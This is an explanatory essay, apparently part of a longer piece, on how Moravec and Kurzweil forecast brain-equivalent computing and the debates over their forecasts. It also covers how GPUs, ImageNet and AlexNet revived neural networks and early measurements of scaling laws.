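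The same reader could have estimated how much computation and data further gains would require. Between the first and last rows of the speech table, computation rose about 15-fold, assuming the number of passes through the data stayed the same, and the error of the network alone fell by 18%. If that trend had continued, halving the remaining error would have taken about 13,000 times as much computation and about 16,000 hours of transcribed speech. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, as was commonly assumed then, it would have taken about 20 years to grow that much. This estimate is crude and probably optimistic, because the last row used better labels and Ellis and Morgan had noticed diminishing returns.

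Predicting what a network would do with a million times more computation would have been much bolder. The speech experiments covered about a 250-fold range, from the smallest network in the grid to the 8,000-unit one. All of these networks had a single hidden layer, so they provided no evidence about whether deeper ones would train. They also provided no evidence for or against the sufficiency claim.

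The modest conclusion held up well in speech recognition. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes the deep networks that had transformed the field as quite similar to the long-standing approach, but with more computing power, larger training sets and better optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) later fitted formulas for the effect of size in speech networks.

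## How did Moravec and Kurzweil arrive at the 2020s?

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing the brain does, plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought over the twentieth century, and extended the curve until it reached that amount. They didn't need to know how well neural networks worked to make their forecasts.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. The retina's light-sensitive cells pass signals through other neurons to about a million output fibres, which form the optic nerve. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions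 to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Therefore

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

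That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs could do the job of a thousand neurons together without imitating each one. When a reader objected that structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec replied that his figure already included any such contribution because he had measured what the whole retina achieves.

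The weak step is multiplying by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina does. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this a "risky extrapolation". The measurements are also rough. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make the brain at least 30,000 times as large, but not necessarily 100,000 times.

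Moravec offered two checks on the result, the first based on memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he guessed that each stores one byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of the brain's speed, which was also the usual ratio in computers. At this ratio, a computer takes about a second to run through its whole memory. The original Macintosh had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, so it seemed fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow. The match between brains and computers depends on his round-number guess about synapses. Moravec suggested that the ratio holds because people want computers that respond at human speed.

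The second check was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. An ordinary computer would therefore need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and it can vary enormously between tasks. By his own figures, people do arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power to win, an efficiency of one third would have seemed plausible too.

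### The falling price of computing

Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. That amount rose about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. After World War II it doubled every two years, then every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He chose $1,000 as the target because a machine that does a person's job makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. The largest supercomputers of 1998 had at least a hundredth of the computing power he estimated for the human brain, but he didn't expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one human.

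In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, short of his estimate for the human brain by a factor of a million. He forecast that they would close this gap in the 2020s. That requires 20 doublings, which would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, 2027 at one every 18 months, and 2037 at one every two years.

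The forecast depended on the trend lasting another three decades. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers had argued in detail that chips could not get much smaller, but chips then improved even faster. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec replied that laboratories already had possible successors to the transistor, and that the industry would pay to develop them when it needed to. This is a reasonable argument from past experience, though it gives no way to identify which warning will turn out to be correct.

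Moravec also had to explain why AI had progressed so little if it depended on computing power, which had grown a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990. He argued that AI researchers hadn't received any of the increase. In the mid-1960s they had used $10 million supercomputers, and by the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations. They spent less on each machine as computing got cheaper, so their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vans across the country. The timing fits his theory but doesn't prove that hardware was the cause, because statistical methods also spread through AI in the 1990s.

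### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec had been making such estimates since he was a student at Stanford in the early 1970s. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. By his estimate, the human visual system could apply 10,000 simple operations per second to a million-point image. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He also compared how fast the brain and the computer could change state. He estimated 40 trillion bits per second for the brain, based on 40 billion neurons each switching up to a thousand times a second, and about 10 million for the computer. He summarised both results as a factor of about a million.

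Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in the next ten years, which would have made human equivalence possible for $1 million by 1986. He compared AI with aviation, where inventors had struggled to build aircraft with weak engines, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly."

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed:

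| Estimate made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort spent on weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

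Moravec's forecast date slipped by more than 40 years, mostly because he stopped assuming a large budget. In 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but nobody started one. Getting the same computing power for $1,000 instead of a few billion dollars takes about 21 doublings of computing per dollar, or more than 30 years at 18 months per doubling.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold, partly because he changed how he scaled up from the retina. He had compared numbers of neurons in 1988 but switched to comparing volumes in 1998, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This change made the target ten times higher, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had expected.

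In 1976, Moravec forecast that computing per dollar would improve a thousandfold in ten years. It improved about 60-fold by 1986, if it doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, as he later reported.

### Kurzweil's larger brain and similar date

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) drew a similar graph from 49 machines. He found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He attributed the acceleration to feedback, because better computers help engineers design the next ones and successful technologies attract more investment.

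Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing after engineers could no longer shrink transistors, though many people expected progress to stop then. He thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he pointed out that computing power had been growing since before the chip, as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally chips. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

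In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in 2019. In *The Singularity*, an interview from around 2001, he said it would take about twenty years and put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. That is 200 calculations per second for each of 100 trillion connections between neurons.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, yet their dates are close. If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 200 adds less than eight years. A large error in the brain estimate therefore shifts this kind of forecast relatively little, but the forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time.

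Kurzweil's dates for AI itself stayed fairly stable. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. By *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he had settled on 2029 for a machine that could pass the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He put the Singularity, when technological change becomes fast enough to break with all earlier history, at about 2045. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, he chose 2045 because the computers produced in a single year would by then have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear why a billion should be the threshold.

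### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, and that understanding how to organise the hardware was even more critical. In the interview he said that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator", and admitted that people doubted the software would arrive. Aaronson left out this condition when he remembered Kurzweil as saying that intelligence would emerge once the computing power was there.

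Kurzweil expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners would show the connections within each brain region in increasing detail. Researchers would turn the scans into mathematical models of what each region does, run the models on computers and check the results against the real brain. He said they had already done this for several dozen regions, and he thought 30 years was a conservative estimate for completing the set. The finished machine would still need an education, but it could learn much faster than a child and copy its knowledge to other machines.

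Kurzweil expected this in time because he thought brain science was growing exponentially too. In his 2005 book he wrote that the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objects that he never turned this into a number of years or compared it with the progress of hardware. Doubling every year multiplies the data by about a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. Whether either increase would be enough to copy a brain depends on how much data the job takes.

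Moravec planned to repeat evolution. Animal intelligence had developed in small steps, each useful to the animal, so he thought engineers could follow the same path without any great theory. In 2000, he described the stages. By about 2010, robots with 5,000 MIPS and minds like a lizard's would do simple chores by following programs. With 100,000 MIPS, robots like mice would learn from rewards and punishments. At 5 million MIPS, robots like monkeys would rehearse tasks in simulation before trying them. Sales of each generation would pay for the next, starting with machines that moved goods around factories and cleaned floors.

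He did expect learning to become more important as computers improved. He pointed out that early programs for reading print used hand-designed features, while the best programs of 1998 learned everything from examples. He predicted that supercomputers in factories, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would process large training sets and that manufacturers would copy the results into robots. This anticipates quite well the difference between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it.

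But Moravec didn't think neural networks were the best way to learn. The journal that published his 1998 paper also printed a debate between him and several readers, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which he wrote that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He thought the brain had to use many slow components in parallel because it had nothing faster, whereas a robot could use a fast processor that did one step after another.

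Kurzweil expected to copy the brain's methods region by region, and Moravec expected engineers to build up specialised programs, so neither based his forecast on the scaling claim.

### McCarthy's objection

Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, had joked that AI was two Newtons and three Einsteins short of the ideas it needed. McCarthy responded to Moravec's essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even on computers a billion times faster.

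His best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If vision takes about a thousand simple operations on each image, and the PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, the machine should fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision at a slower pace.

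Moravec had a partial answer in his essay, which was that more power would let researchers try several methods and keep the best. That is hardly possible if each image takes two days. By 1998 he could also cite programs that found three-dimensional objects in clutter, given about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. But his answer concedes a good deal to McCarthy, because it implies that researchers don't yet have the method and that faster computers help them find it. McCarthy also conceded something to Moravec, admitting that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power.

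They disagreed partly because they worked on different problems. A program that proves theorems handles a few symbols at a time, and a 1-MIPS computer can do a lot with them, but a single image could fill the computer's memory. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec wrote that the idea that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he wrote that researchers avoided the subject of hardware partly because raising it might make AI look impractical and lose its funding.

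### Was AI short of processors or of knowledge?

Hanson pointed out that Moravec had taken his evidence from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought slow computers were limiting progress there. They had chosen problems where the main limit seemed to them to be the amount of knowledge in a program. Progress in Moravec's examples would naturally follow the speed of computers, but that gave no reason to expect the same in the other fields.

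Moravec replied that those researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of our intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec said that computing power was the current bottleneck, and that others would appear if a few researchers suddenly received far more of it. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would do the necessary experiments and data gathering. I think Hanson had the better of this exchange, because Moravec's hope did not answer his question.

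Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it was the typical one, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec tested the idea with a simple model. If a thousand researchers had 100-MIPS computers that doubled in power every year, they would each have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time, so even in his view, the hardware was not enough without a lot of human work.

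Moravec had also tried to get ahead of the trend. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical programming one of Hillis's Connection Machines. Its 4,096 processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, the equivalent of two of his desktop workstations.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who also joined the debate, thought that Moravec overemphasized speed. An earlier AI programme, the Fifth Generation project, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but little had come of it. Duch thought that both speed and the right structure were necessary. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, while AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a good reason to think that more power was necessary, but Duch had already accepted that.

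### Was the brain estimate too low?

Anders Sandberg, another commentator, suggested that Moravec's figure for the brain might be 10 to 100 times too low, but his first argument seems to contain a slip. He proposed comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes, and estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Putting those ratios into Moravec's calculation gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's 100 million would be too high.

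Sandberg's other argument supports a higher figure. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are about 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is 100 times Moravec's estimate and half of Kurzweil's.

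Moravec replied that counting signals measures how busy the neurons are, when what matters is the result they produce. He defended using volume because evolution can make two small neurons or one large one with the same resources. He accepted that the retina might not be typical, but didn't know in which direction. It has to be thin and transparent. That might have forced evolution to pack more computing into it than into the rest of the brain, or it might have ruled out the best designs.

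The disagreement has only a modest effect on the forecast date. A hundredfold error is between six and seven doublings, which would delay the forecast by about seven years at the pace of the late 1990s, or ten at the pace of the 1980s.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that dating human-level AI by comparing computers with biology never works, and he used Moravec as an early example. Part of the essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec presents *Mind Children* in 1988 and says that the book projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts".

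Some readers objected that Moravec had made no such prediction. In *Mind Children* he wrote that, if computing kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would reach the necessary 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the price of the personal computers as $10,000.) The 2010 date is therefore a claim about expensive hardware. He also thought that AI progressed with the computers that ordinary researchers could use, which points to the later date. Elsewhere in the book he described robots that would work alongside people in half a century, reasoning far better than people, with perception and movement roughly equal to theirs.

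Moravec's writing from soon afterwards fits this reading. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to produce machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. In 1998 and 2000 he still expected lizard-like robots by about 2010. The 1998 and 2000 statements are weaker evidence because he could have changed his mind after 1988, but the 1991 statement is hard to reconcile with a forecast of human-level AI by 2010.

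Yudkowsky would have had a stronger case against Moravec's work from the 1970s. In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec proposed a system that could provide the means for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", though only if someone paid for the machine.

Moravec was less clear about when he expected human-level AI. His 1998 paper predicted that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, but that computers would need another half century to match people at their strongest skills, such as movement and social interaction. In the debate that followed, he wrote of working patiently towards "AI around 2020", and also of four decades of robot evolution. His hardware forecast can therefore be checked against a date, but his claim that this hardware would be enough for human-level AI could refer to any time from about 2020 to about 2050.

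## What changed between the 1990s and 2012?

In 1998 the best-known neural networks read digits on bank checks. By 2012 a neural network trained by the same basic method had won the leading contest in recognising photographs. In a lecture on backpropagation, Hinton named three obstacles that had held the method back: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the random starting weights of deep networks were so small that the gradients died out. His multipliers are only rough, since he gives different ones in other talks. Different groups dealt with these obstacles at different times, so it is possible to see some of what each change contributed.

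### Training one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) had the first well-known success with deep networks, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They got around the fading gradients by training each layer separately before training the whole network. Most of this pretraining needs no labels.

The computer takes an image and works out which hidden units in the first layer turn on. It then reconstructs the image from those units, and works out which units the reconstruction would turn on. Each weight changes as follows:

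change in weight = step size × (how often the pixel and the unit are on together for real images − how often they are on together for reconstructions)

Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of the real images but only 40% of the reconstructions. With a step size of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.02, so they will turn on together more often and the reconstructions will look more like the real images. When the layer is good enough, the researchers freeze its weights and train the next layer on its outputs, so no training signal has to travel through more than one layer.

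Hinton and his colleagues built a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, and tested it on the digits that Bell Labs had used in 1995, now known as MNIST. Pretraining took a few hours per layer and gave a test error of 2.49%. Adjusting all the layers together lowered it to 1.25%, and the whole training took about a week. The best support vector machine had an error of 1.4% on the same task, and the best plain network trained by backpropagation had 1.51%.

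These differences are small, at 15 and 26 digits out of 10,000, and chance alone could easily shift each score by about ten digits. The comparison also excluded methods that use the layout of the pixels, such as convolutional networks. LeNet-5 had already reached an error rate of 0.95% without extra training images, and a later convolutional network had reached 0.4% with distorted ones. The 2006 result was important mainly because a fully connected network with three hidden layers had trained well, when most people expected a third layer to be useless or harmful.

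Hinton and colleagues also argued that a network that learns to model images can have more parameters without overfitting, because an image carries far more information than its label. A label that picks one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels carry about 200,000 bits, far fewer than the network's 1.7 million weights. They pointed out that their network had only about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and suggested that competing with people at recognising shapes might take much bigger networks.

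In *Deep Belief Nets*, a tutorial at the NIPS conference, Hinton (2007) taught other researchers to pretrain a network on unlabelled data, one layer of features at a time. He promised that ordinary training for classification would then work much better. For the next few years, many researchers thought that deep networks needed pretraining.

### Why graphics cards suit backpropagation

Slow computers still limited the size of pretrained networks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, listed recent examples with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor.

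A graphics processor (GPU) is the chip that draws the images in a video game. It has many small processors that work on different parts of the screen at the same time. Neural networks suit it because nearly all the work in training them is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and the computer processes 192 examples at once. Put the inputs in a table X, with one row per example, and the weights in a table W, with one column per unit. Leaving out the biases, the forward run through the layer and the two backward calculations are

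sums for all units = X × W

gradients for the weights = Xᵀ × D

gradients for the inputs = D × Wᵀ

D holds the gradients for the sums, and ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. The first line produces 192,000 sums, each of 1,000 products. No sum depends on any other, so hundreds of processors can calculate them at the same time. The other steps, such as applying the curve to each sum, take little computation.

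Training is harder to split between separate computers because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the computers have to exchange results constantly. Moravec had lost most of his Connection Machine's power to this kind of communication in 1992. The processors on a graphics card share a fast memory, but moving data onto the card is slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed for the whole job. They solved this by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training and sending over the examples in large batches.

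The graphics card was between 12 and 72 times faster than a dual-core processor running well-optimised software. The largest networks gained the most, because large tables keep all the card's processors busy. Training a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. A four-layer network with about 100 million parameters took around a day to train. Until then, researchers had avoided large networks because they took so long to train.

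Raina and his colleagues measured speed and didn't show that larger networks were more accurate. They thought the larger networks might be, partly because of Banko and Brill's results with larger amounts of text.

Nobody had designed this hardware for neural networks. Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for other work had to rewrite their calculations as drawing operations. Nvidia, which makes the cards, then released CUDA, a system for programming them directly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. According to Understanding AI, few people wanted it, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. Moravec had expected robots to do better with one fast processor that worked step by step, but the revival of neural networks relied on hardware that did many slower steps at once.

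### Speech recognition

Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told the audience at a conference that year that they should all buy Nvidia's cards. He then wrote to Nvidia, saying he had just recommended its cards to a thousand researchers and asking for a free one, but the company refused.

By 2012 Microsoft, Google and IBM were also using deep networks for speech. These networks did the same job as the Berkeley networks of the 1990s but had more layers. Speech researchers could adopt them without rebuilding the rest of their systems, and they already had hundreds of hours of transcribed recordings. Researchers working on photographs had no comparable data until 2009.

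### The old algorithm with more computing

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, tested whether plain deep networks really didn't work or just needed more computing power and training time. They trained five networks on MNIST with a single graphics card. They used ordinary backpropagation and an S-shaped activation function, without pretraining or convolution.

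| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 4 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 5 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The five-layer network beat the previous record error rate of 0.39%, held by a pretrained convolutional network, by only four test digits. That margin is too small to prove that the plain network was better. But it did at least as well as much more complicated methods, and its error rate was about an eighth of the 2.95% that Bell Labs had measured for a plain network with two hidden layers. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, lowered the error rate to 0.31% by combining several of these networks.

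The card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without it, training the best network would have taken more than six months, which helps explain why nobody had published this experiment before. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

They also distorted all 60,000 training images afresh before each pass, by rotating, stretching and warping them, so the network rarely processed the same image twice. They credited this with keeping the network from overfitting despite its 12 million weights. The method works for digits because a slightly bent 7 is still a 7, but no simple distortion turns a photograph of one dog into a photograph of another.

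They also chose good starting weights, drawn from the range between −0.05 and 0.05. For layers of 1,000 units, the formula that Glorot and Bengio published the same year gives almost the same range, while the common rule that Glorot and Bengio criticised gives about −0.03 to 0.03. The group had therefore avoided one of the obstacles in Hinton's list, though they credited their success to hardware.

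The table is weaker evidence for depth than for size. The network with nine hidden layers performed worse than the ones with four or five, and took nearly as long to train as the best one.

### Fourteen million labelled photographs

Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, had already built a collection of 9,000 photographs in 101 categories. When she arrived at Princeton in 2007, she decided to build a larger one, ImageNet, covering nearly every kind of object people can name. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and planned to find pictures through web searches and have students check them. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut that to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the finished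 collection.

A mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". Understanding AI reports that people doubted whether the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. Li has said that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data". That is too sweeping for language research, where people at Microsoft and Google had been arguing for more data for years, but it may well be true of computer vision. When Li presented ImageNet at the field's main conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster instead of a talk.

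She then turned part of the collection into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The previous standard contest had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

Each test image has one official label, but a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the image alone doesn't show which one the label refers to. The contest therefore allows a program five guesses per image and counts the answer as correct if any guess matches the label. The top-5 error is the percentage of test images for which all five guesses are wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

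Support vector machines using hand-designed image features won the first two contests, with top-5 errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Li began to think that the critics had been right. They had a point about existing methods, which had stopped improving even though a million labelled photographs had been available for three contests. The best of these methods had an error of 26.2% in 2012, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

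### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained the 2012 winner, a convolutional network now known as AlexNet, at the University of Toronto. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, which was 37% lower than the runner-up's. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% comes from an entry that also used extra ImageNet photographs, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

AlexNet closely resembled the LeNet designs of the 1990s:

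| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Parameters | about 60,000 | about 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 digits, plus distorted copies | 1.2 million photographs, plus altered copies |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hardware | one Sparc 10 workstation | two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards |
| Training time | about 20 days | 5 to 6 days |
| Result | 0.9% error | 16.4% top-5 error |

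The usual layer counts, seven for LeNet-5 and eight for AlexNet, understate the difference in depth. LeNet-5's count includes two layers that mainly shrink the image, while AlexNet's leaves such layers out. Counted the same way as AlexNet, LeNet-5 had five layers. The Toronto group found that removing any one of AlexNet's five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters. Depth therefore seems to have helped in a way that the number of parameters doesn't capture.

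AlexNet had 1,000 times as many parameters as LeNet-5 but only 20 times as many training images, and overfitting was a serious problem. Its designers reduced overfitting by altering the training images and by using dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training. The network also used rectified linear units.

The memory on the graphics cards and how long the group was willing to train the network limited its size. The group wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. They were making the scaling claim, at least for recognising images, and had just tested networks of different depths on a hard problem.

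Hinton's multipliers look about right against these figures. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010. Their graphics card was 40 times faster than a 2010 processor, so it was at least 800 times faster than a late-1990s one. AlexNet used two newer cards. ImageNet had 1.2 million labelled training photographs, about 165 times as many images as the first zip-code reader had, but only 20 times as many as LeNet-5 had. "Hundreds of times too small" is a fair description of 1989 and an exaggeration for 1995, at least for digits. The shortage was probably worse for photographs, since nobody had a large labelled collection.

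Hinton's diagnosis suits him, since he had defended the method for decades and blames almost everything except the method. AlexNet's results don't show how much of its success came from size and how much from dropout and the new units, because the Toronto group changed them all together.

### Why pretraining turned out to be unnecessary

AlexNet won the field's main contest in 2012. The Toronto group trained it by backpropagation from random weights, without first training each layer on unlabelled images. That extra step had been the central idea of the 2006 paper, whose lead author was part of the Toronto group.

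Pretraining had given the weights starting values from which gradient descent could make progress, and it had drawn information from images when labels were scarce. By 2012, better random starting weights and rectified units could make gradient descent work with a few lines of code, and ImageNet's labels supplied much of the information that pretraining had drawn from images. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, 60 times as many as the MNIST labels. That is still well under one bit for each of AlexNet's parameters, which may be why AlexNet also needed dropout and altered copies of the training images.

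The argument for pretraining was still reasonable when labeled data was scarce. Cireşan and colleagues said in 2010 that pretraining seemed promising for small training sets, though their own networks did not use it.

Other researchers were still enlarging networks that learned without labels. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) tested whether a network with a billion connections could learn to detect faces from 10 million unlabelled internet images. It could, but training took three days on 1,000 machines. AlexNet trained in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, so a university group could afford to copy it.

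### How quickly computer vision switched

Before AlexNet, most computer-vision researchers didn't think a neural network could compete with features designed by hand. Around 2012, their leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Li thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact" when she heard who had won. Krizhevsky presented the results to a packed room in Florence in October 2012, and LeCun stood up afterwards and called them proof. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

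The other teams changed their methods within a year. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 24 teams entered the 2013 contest, more than in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams did. AlexNet's approach was evidently not hard to copy, since nine of the 18 teams in the main classification task in 2013 beat its 16.4% error rate and 16 beat the 2012 runner-up.

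Oxford's team had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012, using hand-designed features and a support vector machine. In 2014 its error rate was 7.3% with convolutional networks, the deepest of which had 19 layers. Google won that year with 6.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error on the same task at about 5%. A network first beat that in 2015, with 3.57%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

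## Did larger networks keep improving after 2012, and were experts still surprised?

After AlexNet, companies enlarged their networks and training sets year after year without knowing how much the next enlargement would gain them. A group at the Chinese search company Baidu tried to measure it. Hestness and colleagues took networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and trained them on larger and larger portions of the available data, each about twice the size of the last. At each step they searched for the network size that did best. The study used about 50 years of computing time on graphics cards. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

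error = a × m⁻ᵇ

Here m is the number of training examples, and b sets how quickly the error falls. Theorists had derived values of 0.5 or 1 for b, but the Baidu group mostly found values between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data if b is 0.5, about seven times as much if it is 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much if it is 0.07. Language modelling was at the slow end of this range.

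Different network designs gave almost the same b, so a better design lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Networks of a fixed size eventually stopped improving with more data, as Cortes and colleagues had found at Bell Labs. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

Error also stayed flat before the power law began. With fewer than about 25 images per category, networks trained on ImageNet did roughly as badly as random guessing. Someone with that little data will see a method that doesn't work, and doubling the data may not help. Aaronson's doubts as a student make sense in that range, but not once error starts to fall.

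### Predicting the next word

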